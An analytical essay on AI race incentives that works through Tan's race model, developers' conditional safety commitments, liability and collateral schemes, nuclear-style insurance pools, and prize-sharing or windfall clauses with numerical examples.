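Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic actor then decides for the group. For AI this may be acceptable, since the group can usually take a safe step later but can't undo a catastrophe. But requiring consent can also block safety measures, because one state's mistake can stop a treaty that every state has to approve.

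The remedies are much weaker if the actors make the same mistakes. AI developers read the same research and use similar tests. If all five relied on one flawed test, they would all be wrong in the same 10 percent of cases, and a majority vote would not correct the error. Conformity can also suppress a dissenter who knows something the others don't, such as an employee who wants to warn the public about a danger that colleagues have dismissed.

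The remedies depend on good faith, which is a more serious difficulty for AI. Bostrom and colleagues assume that every actor cares only about the common good. But a developer that expects to profit from a step has a reason to take it even if the group considers it harmful, and it can still do so if only the conscientious developers conform.

I think Tan's formula for the threshold with a saviour premium describes a different problem from the unilateralist's curse, which he says it formalises. An actor under the curse wrongly thinks that its step is better than nobody acting. Tan's actor may know that deploying is worse than nobody deploying (−11 instead of 0), and it deploys only because it expects its rival to do so. His formula also has no terms for actors' errors or the number of actors, which produce the 41 percent. If A is the safer actor and B is certain to deploy, A lowers the risk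 by going first, and nobody has made a mistake.

The curse makes it likely that at least one developer in a race will underestimate the danger of its own AI, and Tan's formula explains why that developer would hurry. Suppose that five developers' AIs all have a true p of 0.2, and that each developer's estimate for its own AI is independently and equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. There is an 87 percent chance that at least one developer will estimate its own p at 0.1. Any developer that does, but judges its rivals correctly, will wrongly believe its AI is safer than theirs and so have a reason to go first.

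### "Others will build it anyway"

Tan's actor deploys because it is sure that its rival will. Outside the model, developers often use this as an argument for building AI: the technology is coming anyway, so a careful developer might as well be the one to build it. If A's AI would take the place of B's, the argument depends on q, the chance that B deploys if A holds back. The total risk is p_A if A builds and q·p_B if it doesn't. Building therefore lowers the risk only if q is above p_A/p_B:

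| A's p | B's p | A's AI lowers the risk if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 10% |

To justify going ahead, a developer that is only slightly safer than its rival has to be nearly certain that the rival will go ahead, but one that is ten times as safe can be fairly unsure.

If both AIs end up in use, the argument fails even when B is certain to build. Under the at-least-one rule, adding A's AI, with a p of 0.10, to B's, with a p of 0.20, raises the total from 0.20 to 0.28. B's AI reduces A's contribution from 10 percentage points to 8 but can't make it negative. To keep the total at 0.20, A would also have to lower B's p to about 0.11, perhaps by sharing safety research or showing that customers want better safeguards.

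Anthropic hopes to have an effect like this through its "Race to the Top", in which it sets an example and market pressure pushes other companies to follow. Amodei says that companies soon take more interest in a responsible practice when recruits turn them down and cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. Mowshowitz considers this a real benefit but argues that Anthropic also induces others to race by racing to superintelligence itself. If so, A's participation in the example might raise B's p instead of lowering it. The recruitment stories suggest that the good effect exists, but they don't show whether it is larger than the bad one.

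Acting on the argument also helps make it true. If five developers each build because they expect the other four to, each is right about the others, and q is high for all of them. An agreement among all five could lower q, so a high q is a reason for one developer not to stop alone, but a poor reason to oppose an agreement.

### What company policies say about competitors

Anthropic's original policy on catastrophic risk didn't depend on what its rivals did. As Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its AI reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with commitments for three situations:

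- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as needed, but only for as long as it believes that its lead is significant.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and will delay until it does.
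- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but "will not necessarily delay".

"Highly capable" meant, roughly, able to compress two years of AI progress into one. The list leaves out the case where competitors are close behind and careless. The risk is probably greatest in that case, and the argument that others will build it anyway is most persuasive there.

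Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies could no longer contribute to safety research. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

Critics online replied that the old policy read as an unconditional promise, and that making it depend on competitors is a massive change. Anthropic's defenders answered that earlier versions had always allowed the company to revise its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Both claims can be true, but rivals have little reason to expect restraint from a developer that may withdraw its promise when they are careless.

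Version 3.0 also sets rules for when Anthropic relies on a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that its own systems add relatively little to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. This promise is sensible because a model's marginal contribution shrinks as rivals become more reckless. But describing those risks as "unavoidably posed" by others assumes that q is 1, which is the point in dispute.

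Anthropic revised the policy in April 2026 to say that the company might also pause in other circumstances, and it describes the changes as mostly clarifications. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 keeps the three situations and says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases they don't cover. Those cases include the missing situation, but Anthropic promises only to consider pausing.

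The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no safety incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. The delay shows that a leading company can slow down briefly without waiting for an agreement. It doesn't show what would happen in a longer pause, and Anthropic's choice of 14 days rather than 60 may mean that it is unwilling to go much slower than its rivals.

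OpenAI says in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the situation had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

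The clause drew criticism when it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). One weakness is that, under the at-least-one rule, its test of overall risk becomes easier to pass as a rival becomes more dangerous. If looser safeguards raised OpenAI's p from 0.02 to 0.06, overall risk would rise by 4 percentage points with a perfectly safe rival, but by only 2 with a rival whose p is 0.5.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival should limit how far standards can fall, but it relies on OpenAI's judgement of another company's safety. If two companies each had a clause like this, both could sincerely believe they had the stronger safeguards, although at most one would be right, and each could loosen its requirements in response to the other.

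### What evidence there is about any one actor

Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which of its three situations applies, and that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is. Published estimates of p for a particular company or country are hard to find, and none of the models described so far uses one. Roussel and colleagues, for example, set p at 15 percent for both states.

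They base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, including the large one by Grace and colleagues (2025) described earlier. They add that median estimates for human extinction are often around 5 percent, and that the estimate for bad or extremely bad outcomes in an older survey was 31 percent. Their 15 percent is a judgement between these numbers, and they note that such surveys are very uncertain.

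Survey answers like these are about AI as a whole, so they correspond to the total risk, not to one actor's p. The p that matches a total of 15 percent depends on the combination rule:

| Assumption | Each actor's p |
|---|---|
| Only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe | 15% |
| Two equally dangerous actors, independent risks | 7.8% |
| Five equally dangerous actors, independent risks | 3.2% |
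| Any number of actors whose AIs all share one flaw | 15% |

Respondents may also have assumed that governments would step in or developers would slow down. If so, the risk from an unrestrained race is higher than their estimates.

Developers publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety test results. In them, developers usually describe risk in words, such as "low" or "high", or state whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A threshold shows what a model could help someone do, but not how likely a catastrophe is. Two companies could give the same rating to models with very different values of p. Anthropic's policy requires reports on the overall level of risk but doesn't require a number.

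A developer may not know its own p very well either. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its delay in 2026. Many may have been trivial, but the company would presumably have overrated its security before it looked. Outside assessors can help because they have less reason to flatter the developer. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to let the non-profit METR assess its models and safety practices. An assessor that examined several developers in the same way could also compare them.

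In Tan's model, the difference between two actors' probabilities matters more than the total, because the saviour premium depends on that difference. If c is 1 and h is 100, an actor that puts its own p at 10 percent and its rival's at 11 percent already has a threshold of zero. No survey or safety test comes close to detecting a difference of one percentage point.

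## Rules that charge the cause of a catastrophe or share the prize

In Tan's model, both actors suffer the harm from a catastrophe whichever of them deploys, so the harm cancels out of each actor's decision to deploy. Tan proposes a charge that only the deployer pays, which wouldn't cancel out, and a rule that makes the winner share its prize with the loser. Tan also calculates how large the charge or the shared portion must be for actors to deploy only when a social planner would.

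### A charge on the deployer

Suppose the leader pays a charge F if its AI causes a catastrophe. As before, c is the cost of the investment, b is the prize for a safe AI and the follower gets no part of it. The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − p)b − ph − pF − c
- Follower: −ph

The shared harm, −ph, cancels out of the comparison as before, but the charge, −pF, remains. The leader now deploys if the prize is above (c + pF)/(1 − p). The planner counts both actors' losses, so it deploys if the prize is above (c + 2ph)/(1 − p). The two thresholds match when F is 2h, twice the loss to one actor. Tan calls this the double liability rule. The multiplier is two because there are two actors. With five, the charge would have to be 5h, plus any harm to bystanders.

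Tan says that a charge of this size eliminates the suicide region, the range of prizes over which the leader deploys even though it expects to lose by it. By his own definition it doesn't, because the charge also lowers the leader's payoff. With c at 1, p at 0.5 and h at 100:

| Charge (F) | Leader deploys if the prize is above | Leader breaks even at a prize of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 102 |
| 20 | 22 | 122 |
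| 100 | 102 | 202 |
| 200 | 202 | 302 |

The leader deploys at an expected loss over a range of 100 in every row. The charge moves this range up but does not narrow it. With a charge of 200 and a prize of 250, the leader expects to lose 26 and the follower expects to lose 50. Each would still rather lead than follow.

This matters less than it seems, because the regulator expects to collect 100 in that example, so the three parties together gain 24 and the planner would approve. The charge stops the deployments that are a net loss for everyone combined. But both actors would still prefer that nobody deployed, so they have a reason to lobby against the charge or evade it.

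A small change to Tan's scheme would close the range completely. Tan leaves the follower's payoff unchanged, so the charge goes to somebody else. If the leader instead compensates the follower for its loss, it needs to pay only h, half the fine, because compensation also removes the follower's fear of being second. The follower's expected payoff from the leader's deployment is then zero, and the leader's is (1 − p)b − 2ph − c. The leader's break-even threshold, its pre-emption threshold and the planner's threshold are all 202.

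### What sets off the charge

The formula charges the leader when its AI turns out to be misaligned, but Tan's text describes a different rule. The leader would post collateral before deploying, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. This makes sense because nobody would be left to collect a fine after an extinction, and a fine adds nothing to the losses of an actor that no longer exists.

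But the two triggers require different amounts of collateral. An actor that deploys without a certificate is certain to lose its collateral, rather than losing it with probability p, so the amount that matches the planner's threshold is 2ph instead of 2h. In the example, that is 100 instead of 200, and it would be 20 if p were 0.1.

A certified actor forfeits nothing, so the harm cancels again. If certified AIs have a p of 0.05, two certified rivals would each deploy for any prize above about 1.05, while the planner would require a prize of 11.6. The collateral therefore enforces certification, but it makes AI only as safe as the certificate requires.

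Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral of 2h if h is the cost of global ruin, since it would exceed the assets of any company or state. He treats the rule as a target for disasters that society survives, and points out that a smaller charge still raises the threshold. He also accepts that an actor might think dominating its rivals is worth losing the collateral. Another difficulty is that his two actors are sovereign states, and no existing regulator could make the United States or China post collateral.

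### Defendants who can't pay

Companies answer to courts, and lawyers have long studied what happens when a defendant owes more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who causes an accident and is liable for $100,000. The person can lose only the $30,000, so the other $70,000 doesn't affect how careful they are. The same problem could arise on a larger scale if an electric utility with assets of $100 million built a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

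An actor with assets of y builds if b is greater than py, however large the harm to others. For example, a company worth 50 units with a 10 percent chance of causing 1,000 units of harm to bystanders faces an expected penalty of only 5 units, while the expected harm is 100 units.

The problem is worse under *strict liability*, where a party pays for any harm it causes, than under *negligence*, where it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and cuts the chance of a disaster from 2 to 1 percent, and the company has assets of 60. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company 1 percent of 60, or 0.6, so it isn't worth buying. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution escapes liability and saves 2 percent of 60, or 1.2, so the precaution is worth buying. But a careful company then pays nothing for the remaining 1 percent risk, so under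 this rule it has no reason to consider whether it should be building at all.

Shavell reviews several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum assets, direct regulation and criminal penalties. Insurance has to be compulsory because the person with $30,000 wouldn't want it: seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay. Compulsory insurance solves the problem if insurers can see how careful their customers are and set premiums accordingly, but it can make things worse if they can't. A utility worth $200 million with a $1 billion policy might skip inspections it would have paid for if its own $200 million had been at stake.

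A minimum-asset rule resembles Tan's collateral, and it has a drawback he doesn't discuss. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules can exclude parties that ought to be allowed to go ahead. A chemical plant might have expected losses of only $100,000 but a worst case of several million. Its owner could be willing to pay the $100,000 but unable to show the required assets of, say, $2 million. For AI, the rule would favour the largest companies, which aren't necessarily the safest.

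### Damages for harm that nobody could compensate

Most of the expected harm from AI may come from disasters so large that no court could make anyone pay for them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil therefore proposes that courts charge for them in advance, by adding punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller accident. These damages would reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused.

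Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's AI has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with $10 trillion of harm, and a 5 percent chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of damage but leaves the courts able to function. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 billion. To make the developer pay for this expected harm in advance, the court would have to add $10 billion/0.05, or $200 billion, to the ordinary damages for the accident.

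This gives developers a strong reason to prevent small accidents, but it doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe less likely. If the developer halved the chance of the small accident without changing the chance of the catastrophe, it would save $5 billion in expected damages and the world would be hardly any safer. A commenter raised this objection under Weil's forum post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and Weil accepted that liability could lead companies to eliminate warning shots without doing much about the larger danger. He answers that damages should depend heavily on how far preventing that kind of accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This is sensible, but a court would have to estimate something that AI researchers disagree about. Tan relies on the same link when he argues that collateral also deters existential disasters, on the grounds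 that the same underlying fault would cause both survivable and existential disasters.

An award of $200 billion also raises the earlier problem of defendants who can't pay. Weil now combines punitive damages with strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the outline of his 2026 talk at Harvard College. *Your AI Breaks It?*, his essay for general readers, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous, and anyone who carries them out must pay for the harm even after taking every reasonable precaution.

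Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see a smaller role for the courts, filling gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the central problem, that developers impose risks on people who have no say. In the models, his proposal would raise the share of the harm that a developer counts, while a regulator would set p directly. Unlike liability, regulation doesn't depend on anyone surviving to sue, but it does require the regulator to know which precautions work.

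### When several companies are to blame

One company might train a model, another might modify it, and a third might connect it to a power grid. Under *joint and several liability*, the victims can collect the whole loss from any responsible party, which can then try to recover some of it from the others. Under *proportionate liability*, each party pays only the part of the loss that matches its share of the blame.

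The difference matters most when one of them is broke. Suppose that a court finds A 30 percent responsible and B 70 percent responsible for a loss of 100, and that B has only 10:

| Rule | A pays | B pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Joint and several | 90 | 10 | 0 |

B pays 10 either way, so neither rule makes it more careful. Joint and several liability gives A a reason to choose its partners carefully, and perhaps to require B to buy insurance before A licenses a model to it. If A and B are rivals that never deal with each other, A has no such influence and must still pay the damages B can't. The rule could then discourage the solvent developer from building while the reckless one continues.

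Liability is harder to assign when nobody can tell whose AI was responsible. The Supreme Court of California faced a similar problem in 1980, when women harmed by the drug DES, which their mothers had taken in pregnancy, couldn't show which company had made the pills. The court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. For AI, market share would be a poor guide to blame, since the most popular system might be the safest. Shapley shares would be fairer. They would split the damages about 61 to 39 in the earlier example of two actors with p at 0.3 and 0.2, but the court would need to know both probabilities.

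### What the law charges now

American law still relies mostly on ordinary negligence. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil writes that this law is limited because victims have to prove negligence and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow bounds. He says other legal scholars dispute this description only at the margins, but his proposals for changing the law are much more controversial.

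California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, lets the state fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of its rules on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. The act counts an incident as catastrophic if, for example, it does more than $1 billion of damage, so the largest fine for one violation is a thousandth of that amount. A developer that follows the rules and still causes a catastrophe owes nothing under the act.

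The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes producers liable without proof of fault when a defective product causes death, injury or property damage. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although courts may presume either in difficult cases. The directive compensates only losses that have happened, so it has no equivalent of Weil's charge for losses that might have happened.

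None of these laws comes close to a charge of 2h, and none binds a state that builds AI for itself.

### Reactor owners who pay for one another's accidents

The American nuclear industry divides the cost of a large accident among all its members, whoever caused it. It didn't always do so. Utilities had largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required owners to carry private cover and had the government pay for larger losses, up to a limit. Congress added the payments from other reactor owners in 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* and a report by the Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, describe how the system works now:

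1. The owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If an accident does more damage than that, every large reactor in the country pays an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor.
3. If that isn't enough either, each reactor can owe up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million.
4. Congress then decides whether to provide further relief.

With 95 reactors in the pool, the shared layer holds about $15 billion, and everything together comes to more than $16 billion. Here is who would pay for accidents of different sizes:

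| Damage to the public | Site's own insurance | Each of the 95 reactors | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | 0 | 0 |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | 0 |
| $30 billion | $500 million | $166 million | $13.7 billion |

For damage in the shared layer, the owner of the reactor that melted down pays no more per reactor than an owner on the other side of the country. This rule is nearly the opposite of Tan's charge. If everyone pays a cost regardless of who caused the accident, that cost cancels out, just as the shared harm does.

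Suppose a precaution at one reactor would remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $5 billion accident. It would prevent an average of $500,000 a year in harm to the public. The site's insurer would save $50,000 of that and the owners of the 95 reactors would together save $450,000, but the owner who took the precaution would save only about $4,700. The pool therefore gives that owner very little reason to take it, though the owner has other reasons for care, including the risk of losing an expensive reactor.

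The pool does give owners an interest in each other's reactors. The owners of the other 94 reactors would save about $445,000 from that precaution, so they have good reason to make sure that somebody takes it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes the industry's inspections. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells the liability cover, sends specialist engineers to the plants and shares their reports with policyholders. Utilities that belong to a separate mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which runs its own inspections and spreads good practice. The institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by sending warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the regulator.

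The pooled charge does not explain all of this. The membership requirement comes from a different insurer, and Trout also mentions peer pressure, the constant threat of regulation and public trust so fragile that one accident could damage every company. A loss of public trust would also be shared, and for most utilities a national turn against nuclear power would probably cost more than $158 million.

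The private insurance, in contrast, distinguishes between operators. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers put considerable effort into pricing each site's risk. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, or 0.22 percent of the $500 million cover. That is a public price for one actor's risk of causing harm, which nobody has for AI. But it covers only the first $500 million of losses, and insurers don't need to estimate truly catastrophic losses because the policy limits protect them.

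### Copying the nuclear system for AI

Trout proposes a similar system for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable up to a cap, regardless of fault, and would have to carry insurance. He argues that a cap wouldn't make developers less careful than they are now, because bankruptcy already limits what they can lose, and the law could set the cap well above that amount. Insurance would also counter the optimism of the leading companies. The developers that most underestimate the risk are the most likely to get ahead, and insurance would make them pay a premium based on an outsider's estimate of the risk instead of their own.

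He adds that raising the cap far above a figure such as $200 billion would probably reduce AI development without making it more careful, which he sees as a reason to keep the cap. In race models, though, less development means that more actors hold back, which is often what the planner wants.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, though it acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". It also describes the Paris Convention, the international version of the nuclear system. Under the convention, private insurance covers at least €700 million, the state where the plant stands adds at least €500 million, and the member states jointly add at least €300 million. If the actors are states, this arrangement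 might suit AI better than the American one because governments contribute directly.

If five developers in an AI pool shared a $200 billion layer equally, each could owe $40 billion. Each would bear 20 percent of the damage it caused in that layer, compared with about 1 percent for a reactor, so pooling would weaken a developer's incentive to take care much less than it weakens a reactor operator's. Developers would have a strong financial interest in inspecting each other, but those that guard their methods closely may not want a competitor's engineers to inspect them.

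The pool also needs members that can still pay after a disaster. An accident at one reactor leaves 94 others running, while an AI catastrophe could ruin every developer at once or lead governments to shut them all down. The nuclear model, like Tan's collateral, is therefore suited to survivable disasters.

### Sharing the prize

The other way to slow a race is to make losing less bad. Suppose that the winner has to give the loser a share g of the prize. In Tan's model the payoffs become:

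- Leader: (1 − g)(1 − p)b − ph − c
- Follower: g(1 − p)b − ph

The leader deploys if b is above c/[(1 − 2g)(1 − p)]. Setting this equal to the planner's threshold gives the critical share:

g = ph/(c + 2ph).

With c at 1, p at 0.5 and h at 100, the critical share is 50/101, or 0.495. Smaller shares achieve surprisingly little:

| Loser's share | Leader deploys if the prize is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
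| 25% | 4 |
| 40% | 10 |
| 45% | 20 |
| 49% | 100 |
| 49.5% | about 200 |
| 50% | never, to get ahead of a rival |

Even if a rule gave the loser 45 percent of the prize, the leader would be willing to deploy for a tenth of the prize that the planner requires. The shared harm still cancels, so leading and following differ only in the share of the prize and the investment cost, which is 1. An actor would prefer to come second only if the winner's extra share of the prize were worth less than 1.

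The critical share stops the leader from deploying at an expected loss, which a fine does not do. At that share, the leader and follower both have an expected payoff of exactly 0 when the prize is 202, and neither wants to deploy if the prize is smaller.

The two measures also strengthen each other. A charge of 20 alone raises the threshold only to 22, and a share of 45 percent alone raises it only to 20, but together they raise it to 220, above the planner's 202. This calculation supports Tan's recommendation to combine the measures more strongly than it supports using either alone, since a charge of 20 is a tenth of the charge that nobody could post.

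### Pledging a windfall

Tan's share goes to the rival, whereas a *windfall clause*, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, commits AI companies to give much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines whether companies would sign one by adding the clause to the 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams cut their safety level s to get ahead.

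The clause has two features, the share t of the prize that the winner must donate and the companies' opinion of where the money goes. The paper measures this opinion as *donation enmity*, written d here. At 0, a company values the donation as much as money in its own hands. At 1, it considers the donated money a complete loss. The clause changes the race as if enmity between the companies had fallen from e to

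e(1 − t)/(1 − td).

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If the winner has to donate half of the prize and d is 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the leader's safety level rises to 0.72. The leader gives up a tenth of the value of winning but is much more likely to survive and benefit from the rest, so its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65.

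In the paper's main example, two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range µ of 2 don't yet know each other's capabilities but will learn them during the race. Without a clause, each expects a payoff of about 0.58. If both pledge the entire prize, neither gains by cutting safety, so the risk falls to zero and each expects a payoff of 1 − d. Both are better off signing if d is below about 0.4.

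Companies gain more from a clause when the race is more dangerous. By the paper's formula, two companies at full enmity with a µ of 1.5 would pledge everything if d were below 0.76, and the threshold for five such companies is 0.95. They would give the money to causes they considered almost worthless because, without the clause, most of them would lose and the winner would probably cause a disaster.

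The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects those who sign from a rival that doesn't, but it also lets any one company block the arrangement.

Companies might also sign early and regret it once they know who is ahead. The paper finds that companies are often even more willing to sign a clause after that point, and concludes that they would rarely want to abandon an early one. That conclusion seems too strong for the paper's main example. A leader that is at least 0.5 ahead would choose complete safety without any clause, so it would give up the donation and gain nothing in return. If d is 0.2 and the companies have pledged everything, the leader does better without the clause whenever its lead is above 0.4, which happens 64 percent of the time. Abandoning the clause would do limited damage to safety, since a leader that far ahead would choose a p below 0.2 anyway,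 but the good causes would lose everything they had been promised.

### Promises that a winner could break

A larger worry is that the winner may refuse to pay. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* repeats O'Keefe and colleagues' concern that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. It argues that companies gain so much from a clause that they have every reason to find a credible way to commit. That is true before the race, but afterwards the winner already has its safe AI and gains nothing more by paying.

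In Tan's model, sharing works only when it is almost equal, so even slight doubt that the winner will share makes it much less effective. Suppose that the treaty promises the loser the critical share of 49.5 percent, but both actors think there is a 10 percent chance that the winner will keep everything. The loser's expected share is then 44.6 percent, and the prize at which the leader deploys falls from 202 to 18.

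Proposals to share the benefits of AI between countries face the same difficulty in a wider setting. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, summarise a report from GovAI, a research organisation, which lists lowering the perceived cost of losing a race among several motives for sharing. The others include economic development, technological independence and rewarding countries that adopt common safety standards. The report sorts the possibilities by what a country would share:

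- **Resources for building AI**, such as computing power, data and training for engineers.
- **Access to finished systems**, for example through subsidies or lower prices in poorer countries.
- **Money**, through a global fund, larger aid budgets or companies that give away profits above a certain level.

Money is the closest to Tan's g, and it doesn't help the recipient build a dangerous AI. It also depends most on the winner's goodwill, since the large profits arrive after the race. Access can begin now, but the provider can withdraw it, and Clare and colleagues warn that leading states may use recipients' dependence to influence them. They also note that markets may spread many of the benefits without any agreement. That would help poorer countries, but it would do little to calm a rival that fears military domination, because no subsidy or dividend can compensate for being dominated.

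Sharing resources is the most credible promise because resources are the hardest to take back. A state that already has the computing power doesn't need to trust the winner to send anything later. But that computing power could also let a lagging rival catch up with the leader, and in most of the models a closer race is more dangerous. Clare and colleagues list misuse and greater competitive pressure among the risks of sharing, and they expect leading states to be selective about what they share and with whom.
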